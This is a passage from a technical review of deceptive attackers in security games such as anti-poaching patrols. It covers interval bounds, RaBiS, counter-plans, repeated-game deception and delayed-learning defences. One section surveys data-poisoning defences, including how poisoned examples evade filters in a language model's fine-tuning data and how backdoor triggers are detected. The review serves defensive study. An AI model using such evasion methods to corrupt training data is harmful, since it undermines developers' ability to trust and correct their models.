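$$(1+f)\,\bar{U}^a(\lambda^{learnt}) - f\,U_{best} \;\le\; \bar{U}^a(\lambda^{true}) \;\le\; (1+f)\,\bar{U}^a(\lambda^{learnt}) - f\,U_{worst}$$

where $\lambda^{learnt}$ is the fitted value, and $U_{best}$ and $U_{worst}$ are the attacker's utilities at its best and worst targets. Suppose the defender sees 37 attacks on A and 23 on B, and fits 0.48. If all ten deceptive attacks fell on A, the honest record was 27 and 23, and the honest λ is 0.16. If all ten fell on B, the honest record was 37 and 13, and the honest λ is 1.05. The truth lies somewhere between these values, whatever the deceptive attacker was trying to achieve.

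### RaBiS

Butler and colleagues try to narrow this range by assuming that the deceptive attacker told its best possible lie. Both ends of the interval in Theorem 1 rise with the honest λ, because more careful honest attackers raise the average utility in the record. When one honest population is more careful than another, the deceptive attacker makes the same choice with both if the choice it makes with each is also available with the other. Otherwise, it induces a higher fitted λ with the more careful population. The best lie therefore never decreases as the honest λ rises, so the honest values that lead to the same fitted λ form an interval.

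Their algorithm, RaBiS ("Range-finding Binary Search"), finds the two ends of that interval by trial. To find the upper end, it does the following:

1. It starts with a range from 0 to some large number M, beyond which attackers are practically rational.
2. It takes the midpoint r and solves the deceptive attacker's problem as if the honest λ were r.
3. If the resulting fitted value is higher than the one the defender observed, r is too high, and the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the upper half.
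4. It stops when the remaining range is narrower than a chosen ε.

A second search finds the lower end in the same way. With M = 10 and an observed value of 0.48, the first guess in the two-target game is 5. If the honest attackers were that careful, the deceptive one could not push the fitted value below 1.57, so 5 is too high. The next guesses, 2.5 and 1.25, give lowest fitted values of 1.21 and 0.61, so they are also too high. 0.625 is possible, and the search then converges to 1.05.

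Assuming that the attacker chose the best lie narrows the range more in some games than in others. If the defender fits a λ of 1.29, the honest λ could be anywhere from 1.05 to 2.75. A deceptive attacker would have attacked only B here, which leaves only 2.75. But if the rational attacker was honest and attacked A ten times, the true value is 1.05, which RaBiS has excluded.

At a fitted value of 0.48, several lies are equally good for the attacker, because any fitted value below about 0.52 makes the defender guard A all the time. An attacker who wastes no more attacks than necessary would turn every honest record between 27-23 and 37-13 into the same total, 37-23, so the assumption would not narrow the range of possible honest records. An attacker who always pushes λ as low as it can would produce that total only from an honest record of 37-13, and the defender could conclude that the honest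 λ is 1.05. The proof works for either attacker, as long as the attacker breaks ties by a consistent rule, but the defender has to know which rule.

The wider range from the inequality avoids both problems and needs far less computation. A cautious defender might prefer it, though the resulting plan would be more conservative.

### When there are only a few attacks

So far the honest attacks have matched the model's probabilities exactly, but in a real record they would not. Honest attackers with a λ of 1.05 strike A 37 times in 50 on average, but 34 or 40 times would not be unusual. A search that compares the record with exact probabilities could return the wrong λ because of this noise.

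Butler and colleagues separate the noise from the behaviour by imagining a random number between 0 and 1 drawn for each honest attack. The targets divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, ordered from the worst target to the best, and each segment is as long as its target's probability of being attacked. The attack falls on the target whose segment contains the number. In the two-target game, B takes up the first 0.46 of the line when λ is 0.16 and the first 0.26 when λ is 1.05. A draw of 0.3 therefore gives an attack on B in the first case and on A in the second.

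If the random numbers stay the same while λ rises, the boundaries between targets can only move towards 0, so each attack stays on its target or moves to a better one. The average utility of the sampled attacks therefore never falls. The earlier proofs use only this property of the exact probabilities, so they also hold for small samples with fixed random numbers.

The defender cannot know which random numbers were actually drawn, so it runs RaBiS with several sets of its own random numbers (ten in the published tests) and takes the smallest interval that covers all the results. The paper calls this a worst-case approach, but it does not prove how likely the interval from ten sets is to contain the true λ. With few attacks and many targets, the actual draw could easily be more extreme than any of the ten.

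### A plan for the worst honest behaviour

With an interval for the honest λ, the defender can choose its coverages. In the planning phase it expects f attacks from the rational attacker for each honest one. The rational attacker will strike its best target, whatever it did before. The defender does not know which target that will be, because it depends on the plan, so it solves a separate problem for each target j:

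$$\max_{x,\,W}\; f\, U^d_j(x_j) + W$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad U^a_j(x_j) \ge U^a_i(x_i) \;\text{ for all } i, \qquad W \le \sum_i q_i(x; \lambda)\, U^d_i(x_i) \;\text{ for all } \lambda \text{ in the interval}$$

along with the usual limits on coverage. W is the defender's utility from an honest attack if the honest λ is the worst one in the interval. The algorithm checks a finite list of λ values, solves the problem for all T targets, and keeps the best plan.

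In a zero-sum game, the highest honest λ is always the worst for the defender, because more careful attackers take more from the defender under any plan. A defender who sees 37 attacks on A and 23 on B therefore plans for honest attackers with a λ of 1.05 and one rational attacker. The defender covers A with probability 0.85, instead of the 1.00 they would choose if they trusted the fitted value.

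The next table gives the defender's average loss per attack under two explanations of this record. In one, the honest λ is 1.05 and the rational attacker struck B ten times to mislead. In the other, the honest λ is 0.16 and the rational attacker honestly struck A ten times.

| Plan | Coverage of A | Rational attacker's payoff | Loss if it lied | Loss if it was honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the fitted λ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
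| Counter-plan | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Maximin strategy | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If the attacker lied, the counter-plan removes the whole effect of the lie: the defender loses 0.72, the same as when that attacker is honest among the same honest attackers. If nobody lied, the defender gives up slightly more by using the counter-plan than it would have saved had the attacker lied. In this game, the counter-plan is therefore worth using only if the defender thinks a lie is at least about as likely as not. Unlike the plan that trusts the record, it does better than the maximin strategy whether or not the attacker lied.

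### What the tests found

Butler and colleagues tested the defence on randomly generated games, mostly with 20 targets and four guards. For each game they simulated 50 honest attacks against each of five training plans, added deceptive attacks, and compared a defender who used the counter-plan with one who trusted the fitted λ. Each point on their charts is an average over more than 200 games.

The counter-plan raised the defender's utility and lowered the deceptive attacker's, and both differences were statistically significant. The paper shows these changes only in charts and gives no numbers. When the defender trusted the record, its utility fell steeply (exponentially, according to the paper) as the share of deceptive attacks in the data grew. With the counter-plan, it fell much more slowly. The number of targets had no notable effect on either side, and games with 30 targets showed the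 same trends.

The deceptive attacker's utility under the counter-plan fell as its share of the attacks, f, rose. A larger share gives it more control over the record, but the defender knows f and gives the rational attacker more weight in the plan when f is larger.

These tests used a more realistic honest λ than most of the 2020 tests. When the researchers varied the deceptive share, they kept the honest λ at 0.4, which is near the values fitted to human players if the payoffs are of similar size. When they varied the honest λ instead, the defender did worst at zero, where honest attackers choose targets at random. The paper's explanation is the same as in 2020, that random attackers have little influence on the record. Random attackers would do the least harm in a zero-sum game, so the result also suggests that the test games were far from zero-sum. In such games, careless attackers may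 hit targets that matter a great deal to the defender but that a rational attacker would leave alone.

The interval for the honest λ widened as the share of deceptive attacks or the honest λ itself increased. The same happens in the two-target game. If the honest attackers struck A 48 times and B twice, and the deceptive attacker then struck B ten times, the defender could only tell that the honest λ was between 1.15 and 3.18.

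Two choices in the experiments may favour the defence. First, the researchers discarded samples of honest attacks that were too far from the expected counts, because such outliers could mislead the search. A park cannot resample its attack history, so if they also filtered the simulated training record, the results are too optimistic. Second, every test included a deceptive attacker. None measured how much the defender loses by using the counter-plan when the rational attacker is honest, which in the two-target game is as much as the defender gains when that attacker is deceptive. The tests also did not compare the counter-plan with the maximin strategy.

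Most of the computing time goes into RaBiS, which has to solve the attacker's whole deception problem at every step. Narrowing a range of 10 to less than 0.05 takes eight steps, so two searches for each of ten sets of random numbers require about 160 solutions. The running time grew in proportion to the number of targets and reached the researchers' limit of 100 minutes well before 500 targets. Computing the plan itself took under ten minutes even with 500 targets. RaBiS took longest when deceptive attacks made up about 30% of the data. With more deception, the interval is wider and the search ends sooner. A park that revises its patrols every few months could wait a few hours for the result, and the ten runs could be done in parallel.

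### What the defender has to know

The defender must know f, but the record does not show who made which attack. An estimate would have to come from other sources, such as informers or arrests. In the two-target game, a moderate error does little harm. If the defender assumed an f of 0.1 when the truth was 0.2, it would cover A with probability 0.91 and lose 0.73 per attack. If it assumed 0.5, it would cover A with probability 0.78 and lose 0.74. Both losses are close to the 0.72 it would lose with the right value. At an assumed f of 0.62 or more, every honest λ from zero to infinity is consistent with the record, and the plan comes close to the maximin strategy.

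This tolerance is largely due to the game being zero-sum, where only the upper end of the interval affects the plan. In other games, the worst honest λ may be the lowest or somewhere in the middle, and an interval that excludes it gives no protection.

The model also has only one deceptive attacker. Several who worked together would be equivalent to one with a larger f. Several who acted independently might lie less than the model predicts, because each would benefit when the guard moved but would prefer that the others make the poor attacks needed to move it. The inequality for the honest λ would still hold if f included all their attacks. RaBiS might not work, because it assumes the record is the best lie a single attacker could tell.

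The assumption that all honest attackers share a single λ is harder to justify. Suppose half of them choose at random and half are perfectly rational. During training they strike A three times in four, which fits a λ of 1.10. If the defender then covers A with probability 0.85, the model predicts a loss of 0.69 per honest attack. But the rational half all switch to B, so the actual loss is 0.75, no better than under the maximin strategy. The defender would make this mistake even after removing every deceptive attack from the record.

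### An attacker who has read the paper

Finally, RaBiS requires that the attacker not expect the defence. The attacker chooses its lie assuming that the defender trusts the record, and RaBiS works backwards from that choice.

In an equilibrium of the whole game, each side would account for the other's reasoning without limit. Butler and colleagues consider this impractical to compute, because the defender does not know how likely each honest λ is and would have to work out the outcome for infinitely many of them. They instead use cognitive hierarchy theory to design a level-2 defence. A level-2 defender accounts for a rational attacker who is honest, or who deceives a defender it expects to trust the record, but not for one who foresees the defence. To support this choice, Butler and colleagues cite experiments in which such models predicted human behaviour better than equilibrium did.

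That evidence concerns people in general, but the deceptive attacker in the model is perfectly rational and has full knowledge of the defender's learning method, so it is strange to assume that the attacker stops at the second step. Research on poisoning in machine learning usually takes the opposite approach. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) lets the attacker know the training procedure and the clean data, on the principle that a defence should hold even then. The policies that Gan and colleagues proposed in 2019 also meet this standard, because they are designed for an attacker who knows the policy.

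In the two-target game, an attacker who expects the counter-plan cannot do better than one who doesn't. If it attacks B all ten times, the defender covers A with probability 0.85, and the attacker earns 0.85 per attack afterwards. If it attacks A all ten times, the defender suspects the honest attackers are more careful than they are, and covers A with probability 0.79. So the attacker tells the same lie as before, but gains only 0.06 per attack instead of 0.15. It would need more than 160 attacks in the planning phase to recover the ten points it lost by lying, compared with 68 against a trusting defender.

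This is reassuring only in games where the attacker always wants the lowest λ it can get. If a moderate λ is best for the attacker, and it knows about RaBiS, it could choose a different value and lead the search to the wrong interval. The range from the inequality would still contain the true value.

### Would removing suspicious records help?

In machine learning, a common defence against poisoning is to delete training examples that look abnormal. Koh and colleagues tested five defences of this kind on classifiers and bypassed all of them. By adding 3% poisoned data, they raised a spam filter's error from 3% to 24%. They did this partly by placing poisoned examples close together, so that each had near neighbours and looked normal.

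Filters still have this weakness. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes anomaly detection as largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically ordinary. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones in a language model's training data and tried several filters. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best one missed more than half.

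Filtering is even harder in a security game because the misleading records are real attacks, and under quantal response honest attackers attack every target with some probability. A snare that a deceptive poacher set in a poor area therefore looks the same in the record as one that a careless poacher set there.

*TraceGuard* (2026) proposes looking for properties that an attacker cannot hide without weakening the attack. In a security game, deceptive attacks must on average fall on poor targets to lower the fitted λ. But honest mistakes also fall on poor targets, so the defender can only check whether there are too many such attacks in the wrong places.

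A made-up example with three targets shows the limits of such a check. Suppose the targets are worth 2, 1 and 0 to an attacker during training, and honest attackers with a λ of 1 strike them 67, 24 and 9 times. The deceptive attacker can add 20 attacks. If it puts them all on the target worth 0, the fitted λ falls to about 0.49. That model predicts about 60, 37 and 23 attacks, but the actual counts are 67, 24 and 29, and a standard test of fit would detect the mismatch. If the attacker instead puts 11 on the target worth 1 and 9 on the target worth 0, the record is almost exactly what honest attackers with a λ of 0.64 would produce. No test on these counts could detect the deception, and λ still falls by about 70% as much as it did in the first case.

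The check therefore limits the lie somewhat, provided honest attackers follow quantal response. The human players in the 2013 experiments mostly didn't, so a defender who used the check on real attackers would probably get constant false alarms.

Other filters keep the records that fit the model best. One of these, TRIM, repeatedly fits a model, keeps a fixed number of the examples with the smallest errors, and fits it again. If set to remove ten attacks from the record of 37 and 23, TRIM would delete ten attacks on B and estimate λ as 1.05. This is correct if the rational attacker lied, but if the attacker was honest, the true value is 0.16 and TRIM has deleted ten honest attacks. RaBiS, or the simpler inequality, can at least allow for both possibilities.

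TRIM also needs the number of records to remove, which is the same information as f. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) point out that most defences for regression (models that predict a number) need the poisoned fraction, which they consider unrealistic. Their attacks, which sacrifice some damage to lower the risk of detection, got past the existing defences, and in some cases a defended model did worse than an undefended one. Their defence, BayesClean, does not need the fraction. It judges each data point by the uncertainty of the model's prediction there, and it improved on earlier defences when the poison was stealthy and plentiful. BayesClean has no direct equivalent for a record of chosen targets, and an attacker who imitates a less careful population leaves no individual record that stands out.

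*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result for a different kind of attack, in which the attacker plants a trigger, a pattern that makes the trained model misclassify on command. Any such attack that works also leaves a trace that a statistical test can detect. The proof requires a data source that was clean at some earlier time, and it covers attackers who alter existing records but not those who add new ones. A deceptive attacker in a security game can only add records. Few parks could name a period when they were certain that no poacher was trying to mislead them. Even if they could, a later change in the pattern of attacks might reflect new prices or new poachers rather than deception.

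Verified examples could replace a clean period, but they have to be reliable. According to *SAGE* (2026), five defences that rely on a verified clean set collapsed in earlier tests even when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. *SAGE* itself learns from a small set of examples that investigators have labelled as either clean or poisoned. In a park, rangers would have to find out who set particular snares to produce such labels. If they could do that for most of the record, they would hardly need a filter, because they could leave out the deceptive poacher's attacks and fit λ to the rest.

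## 2019 to 2023: manipulation over repeated rounds

A deceptive attacker loses utility while the defender is learning and gains only later. In the two-target game with 50 honest attacks, the attacker needed 68 more attacks to make up for what it lost on ten misleading ones. This figure is for a defender who keeps the bad plan the whole time. A defender who keeps recording attacks and revising patrols may correct the mistake sooner. The attacker then has to decide in every round whether another misleading attack is worth the loss.

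### Updating beliefs after each attack

Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, studied a defender who faces the same attacker for a fixed number of rounds, with one attack per round. The defender knows the possible attacker types and how likely each one is, but not which one it faces. Both sides move at once, so the attacker does not see the coverages first. After t attacks, the defender's belief about the type follows Bayes' rule:

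$$p(\theta \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p_\theta \prod_{s=1}^{t} y^\theta(i_s \mid h_{s-1})$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the initial probability of type θ, $h_t$ is the record after t rounds, and $y^\theta(i_s \mid h_{s-1})$ is the probability that type θ would attack target $i_s$ given the earlier record. The result depends on how the defender expects each type to behave. A single attack can be enough to identify the attacker's type if the defender expects every type to be honest, but it is weaker evidence if the defender expects some lies.

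A made-up game with two rounds shows the difference. The defender has one guard for two targets, A and B, and loses 1 whenever an attack succeeds. A type-1 attacker gains 3 from a success at A and 1 from a success at B, and a type-2 attacker has these values reversed. The two types are equally likely, and failed attacks have a payoff of 0. In the first round, the defender covers each target with probability 1/2.

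A trusting defender takes an attack on A as proof of type 1 and covers A with probability 3/4 in the second round. A type-1 attacker who honestly attacks A in both rounds expects 1.5 in the first and 0.75 in the second. If it attacks B first, it expects only 0.5 in that round, but the defender takes it for type 2 and moves most of the coverage to B. The attacker then expects 2.25 from attacking A in the second round.

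A defender who anticipates this does better. In equilibrium, each type of attacker attacks its less valuable target half the time in the first round, so the defender learns nothing about the type from the first attack. The defender then has a 2/3 probability of covering the target that was just attacked, which gives the attacker the same total payoff over the two rounds whether or not it lies.

| | Attacker's total | Defender's total loss |
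|---|---|---|
| Honest attacker, trusting defender | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| Lying attacker, trusting defender | 2.75 | 1.25 |
| Both sides anticipate each other | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The first row assumes that the attacker splits its second attack evenly between the targets, which are then equally good for it. The wary defender avoids the extra loss, but the attacker still gets half of what it could gain by fooling a trusting defender.

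For larger games, Nguyen and colleagues compute such equilibria by working backwards from the last round, when the attacker has no reason to lie. They prove that some equilibrium depends only on past attacks, not on where the guards stood. With five targets and one guard, this reduces the records the defender must plan for in the third round from 625 to 25. Even so, solving a three-round game with five targets took more than 24 minutes.

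The simulations used random payoffs, and each average covered 220 games. The attacker lied most often when the defender was initially unsure of the attacker's type. When the defender was nearly certain from the start, an attack could do little to change its belief. The attacker lied more often when there were more targets and less often when there were more guards. It lied somewhat more often in the first round of three-round games than in the first round of two-round games, because it had longer to benefit. An attacker that lied in the first round often lied again in the second, while one that had been honest seldom started lying in the second round if the defender already thought its true type likely.

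The researchers then compared three situations like those in the table, using games with three rounds, five targets and two types. Deceiving a trusting defender brought the attacker a significant gain and the defender a significant loss. When the defender allowed for lies, both the gain and the loss shrank drastically. These results appear only in charts. Each game had only three attacks in total, so the results are little help in estimating how long a poacher would have to keep up a lie before they benefited from it.

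The Stackelberg version, in which the attacker sees the coverages before each attack, is harder to analyse, and the researchers leave open whether it always has an equilibrium. They prove one result for the smallest case, with two targets, two types and one guard. If all rewards are positive, all penalties are negative, and the defender chooses a single plan after each record instead of randomising among plans, there is an equilibrium in which the attacker always picks the target that is best for it in the current round.

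Nguyen and colleagues see this as support, at least in this simple setting, for earlier work that assumed honest attackers. The support is limited because the defender in an equilibrium already accounts for possible deception, while most of the learning algorithms in that earlier work would have treated deceptive behavior as honest.

### Shortcuts for longer games

A defender who wants to plan for lies has to decide what to do after every possible record of attacks. With 20 targets, there are about 1.3 billion possible records before the eighth round.

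To get around this, Nguyen, Butler and Xu (2020), in *Tackling Imitative Attacker Deception in Repeated Bayesian Stackelberg Security Games*, made the simplifying assumption that the attacker chooses a false type at the start and plays every round as that type would. They found a way to compute the exact equilibrium when the attacker is honest, and used it to build a counter-strategy against an attacker who imitates another type.

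Two shortcuts make the computation manageable. With limited lookahead, the defender plans only a few rounds ahead. With limited memory, it considers only some of the possible attack histories. With 20 targets, for example, a defender that tracked only the last two attacks would have 400 cases to plan for.

According to Kinsey, the counter-strategy gave the defender significantly more utility, and the attacker significantly less, than ignoring the deception did, with or without the shortcuts. Both shortcuts could have drawbacks against a more flexible attacker. A defender who looks only two rounds ahead may not see why an attacker would accept losses now for a gain in the fifth round. A defender who remembers only recent rounds might overlook early honest attacks that contradict a later lie, although they would also forget early lies.

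If the attacker is assumed to keep to one false type, deception is easier to counter than in the 2019 model, where the attacker could lie in one round and be honest in the next.

### A defender who refits every round

Both of these models require a list of attacker types. A park that fits a behaviour model to its records has no such list, but it can refit the model whenever it records new attacks. Nguyen and Sinha analysed this case in 2023. In each round, their defender fits a model to all attacks so far, computes the best plan against that model, and plays that plan while the attacker makes its next attacks. They say that the PAWS system for ranger patrols has used this kind of repeated process.

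The attacker knows how the defender learns and chooses all its attacks to maximise its total payoff:

$$\max_z\; \sum_t \sum_i z_{t,i}\, U^a_i(x_{t,i})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad w_t \in \arg\min_w L(X_{t-1}, Z_{t-1}, w), \quad x_t \in \arg\max_x U^d(x, w_t), \quad \sum_i z_{t,i} \le k$$

Here $z_{t,i}$ is the number of attacks on target i in round t, and the attacker can make at most k attacks per round. The records $X_{t-1}$ and $Z_{t-1}$ contain all earlier plans and attacks, respectively. The defender chooses the model parameters $w_t$ that minimise its prediction error L on these records. In the first round it has no data, so it might play the strong Stackelberg equilibrium plan.

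This objective, unlike GAMBO's, includes what the attacker gives up by making misleading attacks. It also includes each attack's effect on all later plans. One attacker makes all the attacks, as in the earlier work on feigned poor judgement.

The two-target game in which the defender loses whatever the attacker gains shows how much refitting can matter. Suppose a perfectly rational attacker makes 100 attacks in each of four rounds, and the defender starts by covering each target half the time. If the attacker is honest, it attacks A every time in the first round. The defender then infers that the attacker is perfectly rational and covers A with probability 3/4 in the remaining three rounds.

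If the attacker instead sends 38 of its first 100 attacks to B, the defender guards A all the time in the second round. The attacker then switches to B, which is now always unguarded. The table gives the attacker's total payoff in each round.

| Round | Honest attacker | Lying attacker, defender plans once | Lying attacker, defender refits every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 112 | 112 |
| 2 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
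| 3 | 75 | 100 | 84 |
| 4 | 75 | 100 | 82 |
| Total | 375 | 412 | 378 |

When the defender refits, the second-round data reduce the effect of the lie. B was the better target in that round, so 100 attacks on it suggest that the attacker chooses targets well. The fitted λ rises from 0.49 to 1.45, and then to 1.90 after the third round. Refitting reduces the attacker's gain over the four rounds from 37 points to 3. If the attacker lied again in the second or third round, it would lose more than it could recover by the end of the fourth.

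The starting plan also matters. If the defender in this game began with the equilibrium plan, both targets would be worth the same to the attacker. The attacker would then lose nothing by attacking B, but the attack would also reveal nothing, because quantal response predicts an even split whatever λ is. A defender can learn about the attacker's judgement only from plans that leave some targets better than others, and under those plans misleading attacks lower the attacker's expected payoff.

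### How the attacker plans ahead

With 28 targets and eight rounds, the attacker has 224 attack counts to choose. Nguyen and Sinha let these counts take fractional values and improve them in small steps, as GAMBO does. The slope of the total payoff with respect to one more attack on target j in round s is

$$\frac{dF}{dz_{s,j}} = U^a_j(x_{s,j}) + \sum_{t>s} \sum_i z_{t,i}\,(P^a_i - R^a_i)\, \frac{dx_{t,i}}{dz_{s,j}}$$

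where F is the attacker's total payoff. The term before the sum is what the attack earns immediately. The sum adds its effect on later rounds. More coverage of a target hurts the attacker in proportion to how often it attacks there, since $P^a_i - R^a_i$ is negative. A misleading attack is worthwhile when it moves enough coverage away from targets the attacker will strike later.

To find how a later plan responds to an earlier attack, the attacker has to follow the effect through every refit in between:

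$$\frac{dw_t}{dz_s} = \frac{\partial w_t}{\partial z_s} + \sum_{r=s+1}^{t-1} \frac{\partial w_t}{\partial x_r}\,\frac{dx_r}{dw_r}\,\frac{dw_r}{dz_s}$$

An attack in round s affects the fit in round t directly, because it stays in the record, and indirectly, through the plans in the intervening rounds. In the two-target game, the 38 attacks on B in the first round moved the guard to A. This made B the better target in the second round, which changed what that round's attacks implied about the attacker's judgement. The attacker computes these effects in order from the earliest round.

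Nguyen and colleagues had used the implicit function theorem for GAMBO, but that approach relies on properties of plain quantal response. Nguyen and Sinha instead model the defender as solving its problems by gradient descent, and track how a small change in the data would alter each step of the calculation.

For example, suppose the defender estimates a number z by starting at zero and halving the remaining distance at each step. Its estimates are 0.5z, 0.75z, 0.875z and so on, so the slope of the estimate with respect to z is 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875, approaching the correct value of 1. The attacker can therefore approximate the slope without a formula for the final estimate. The same approach works for any behaviour model whose predictions change smoothly with its parameters.

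The search can still stop at a local maximum, so the researchers repeated it from five starting points. Each search took about 30 steps, and at each step the attacker had to simulate the defender's learning and planning in all rounds. Running time grew in proportion to the number of targets. The charts go up to 20 minutes for four rounds and 60 minutes for eight.

### When the attacker assumes the wrong model

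An attacker may know that a park learns from its records but not which model it fits. Nguyen and Sinha tested three models: quantal response, SUQR, and SHARP, which extends SUQR with a function for how people distort probabilities. They tried all nine combinations of the model the attacker assumed and the model the defender used. In every case, the defender also solved its problems with a different algorithm from the one the attacker assumed.

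The tests used 60 random games, with rewards from 0 to 10 and penalties from −10 to 0. The two sides' interests ranged from unrelated to completely opposed, and the attacker could make up to 50 attacks per round. With 12 targets and four rounds, an attacker who assumed quantal response had the following results:

| Model the defender used | Attacker's average utility |
|---|---|
| Quantal response | 1.03 |
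| SUQR | 0.41 |
| SHARP | 0.20 |
| None (both sides play the equilibrium) | 0.03 |

The attacker therefore kept 38% of its gain when the defender used SUQR and 17% when the defender used SHARP. In most other combinations, an attacker who lied using the wrong model also did substantially better than at the equilibrium. The exception was an attacker who assumed SHARP, the most complex model, when the defender used quantal response, the simplest. In games with 12 targets, this attacker did worse than if it had not tried to manipulate the defender. Nguyen and Sinha compare this with a finding in machine learning that attacks designed on overly complex models often fail to transfer to other models. They suggest that an attacker who does not know the defender's model should assume a simple one.

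Keeping the model secret reduces the attacker's gain but does not make the defender safe, because the defender's utility fell significantly whether or not the attacker had assumed the right model.

These losses are hard to interpret, however, because they are measured against games without manipulation, in which the defender plays the equilibrium plan and does not learn. SUQR replaces expected utility with a weighted sum, so it cannot exactly describe a perfectly rational attacker. A defender who fitted it to honest attacks would probably also do worse than the equilibrium plan. Some of the loss may therefore come from the wrong behaviour model rather than from manipulation. Testing a defender who learns from an honest attacker would separate the two effects.

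The attacker's average gain per round was smaller in games with eight rounds than in games with four. As the record of attacks grows, each new attack has less influence on the fitted model, but a misleading attack still requires the attacker to give something up. The two-target example shows the same pattern over four rounds. The decline depends on the defender giving old and new attacks equal weight. A defender who discards old records to keep up with changing prices or animal movements would also give each new misleading attack more influence.

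Nguyen and Sinha leave defences for future work. Their defender trusts the record in every round, even after its predictions have repeatedly failed.

### Reacting slowly on purpose

The attacker in those simulations values a payoff in the eighth round as much as one in the first. Real attackers may be less patient, since they may move away or go to prison before they benefit from a lie. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) shows how a defender can take advantage of this impatience by delaying its response to new data.

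In their model, one attack takes place per round, and the attacker discounts future payoffs by a factor of γ per round, where γ is between 0 and 1. For example, γ is 0.99 if the attacker has a 1% chance of arrest after each attack. The attacker's effective horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), is then 100 rounds. The attacker knows the defender's learning algorithm and can work out when misleading the defender would increase its total discounted payoff.

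Suppose the defender's plan in each round uses only attacks that are at least D rounds old. A lie told today cannot change anything for the next D rounds. If payoffs range from 0 to 1, everything the attacker could gain after that is worth at most $\gamma^D H$ today. Setting

$$D = \lceil H \ln(H/\varepsilon) \rceil$$

brings this value down to at most ε. The attacker will then never choose a target that is more than ε worse than its best one. With ε = 0.01, the defender has to wait 70 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 922 rounds if γ is 0.99.

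This formula covers the worst case, in which a lie could raise the attacker's payoff from nothing to the maximum, so a shorter delay may be enough in a particular game. In the two-target game with 50 honest attacks and ten by the rational attacker, suppose γ is 0.99 for each of the rational attacker's own attacks. Its best lie is to attack B nine times, which loses it about 8.6 points and gains it about 12.4, both in present value. If the defender waits for that attacker's next 38 attacks before acting on the record, the gain falls to 8.5, which is less than the loss. The general formula would require a delay of 571 attacks.

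Revising the patrols less often does not have the same effect. If a park updates its plan every January using all the attacks up to the end of December, a poacher can attack deceptively in December and benefit almost immediately. To prevent this, the park would have to leave out the most recent attacks. Haghtalab and colleagues describe one way to do this when data arrives in batches. The defender alternates between two copies of its learning algorithm, so that each copy's latest data does not affect a plan until a full batch later. This at most doubles the defender's cumulative loss.

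Slow reaction also has a disadvantage in the four-round example, where frequent refitting removed most of the attacker's gain. Delay discourages lies, but any lie that still benefits the attacker will distort the patrols for longer. Delay therefore works best against impatient attackers, because a patient one would wait it out and then exploit the bad plan until the defender corrected it.

### Learning from nearly honest answers

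Even with a long delay, the attacker can lie when two targets are almost equally good, because it loses almost nothing by doing so. A learning algorithm has to tolerate these lies. Haghtalab and colleagues designed Clinch, an algorithm for security games that does this.

It relies on the fact that, among plans that waste no coverage on targets the attacker would ignore, the best plan for the defender also gives the attacker the lowest payoff. Suppose the defender tries a plan that covers target A with probability 1/2, and the attacker strikes A. The best plan must cover A with at least that probability. If it covered A less, the attacker could get more by striking A than it got under the trial plan, so the best plan would not give the attacker the lowest payoff.

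Clinch uses each attack to raise one of these lower limits, and takes its next trial plan from the centre of the plans that remain possible. In the two-target game, where the correct coverages are 3/4 and 1/4, it would proceed like this:

| Trial | Coverage of A / B | Target attacked | New lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 / 0.33 | A | A at least 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.56 / 0.22 | A | A at least 0.56 |
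| 3 | 0.70 / 0.15 | A | A at least 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.80 / 0.10 | B | B at least 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.77 / 0.16 | B | B at least 0.16 |

The coverages cannot add up to more than 1, so A's coverage must now be between 0.70 and 0.84, and B's between 0.16 and 0.30. Clinch sets each limit slightly below the coverage it tried, to allow for small lies. The number of trials grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, whereas in the best earlier algorithm it grew with the cube of the number of targets.

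### What the delay costs

Haghtalab and colleagues measure the cost as regret, which is the defender's total shortfall compared with playing the equilibrium plan against an honest attacker in every round. For T targets and N rounds, their delayed version of Clinch has regret of at most

$$O\!\left(T \log\frac{CT}{W}\, \log N \;+\; T H \log^2\frac{CTH}{W}\right)$$

The constant C limits how gently or steeply payoffs can change with coverage. Every target the attacker might ever choose can receive coverage of at least W and still be the attacker's best choice. The part of the bound with log N comes from the trials, and the part with H comes from playing imperfect plans between them. Total regret grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero. But if the attacker's horizon is ten times as long, the defender loses at least ten times as much during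 the delays.

The bound applies when the defender knows γ. A defender that does not know γ can run several searches in parallel, each with twice the delay of the one before, and combine their results. The regret then rises by roughly a factor of log N.

These are good results in theory, but the hidden constants could be a problem for a real defender. Suppose there are 20 targets, C is 2, W is 0.1, and the attacker's horizon is only ten rounds. To reduce its shortfall to 0.05 per round, the algorithm would wait 194 rounds after each trial, and it needs many trials. A harbour or airport with a handful of serious attacks in its history would never finish the search. A large park might record enough snares, but the search would take years, and the poachers and animals would probably change in that time.

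The defender's loss from waiting also depends on how it covers the targets in the meantime. In the two-target game with 50 honest attacks, a delay of 38 attacks by the rational attacker means 228 attacks in all. If the defender kept covering each target half the time, it would lose about 1.28 per attack, compared with 0.72 once it adopted the plan based on an honest record. It would then take more than 2,000 attacks before the benefit of preventing the lie made up for the loss during the delay. If the defender played the maximin plan while waiting, about 290 would be enough. The published algorithm leaves all targets unguarded between trials in its first stage. This does not affect how the bound grows, but a real defender would want to play the maximin plan instead.

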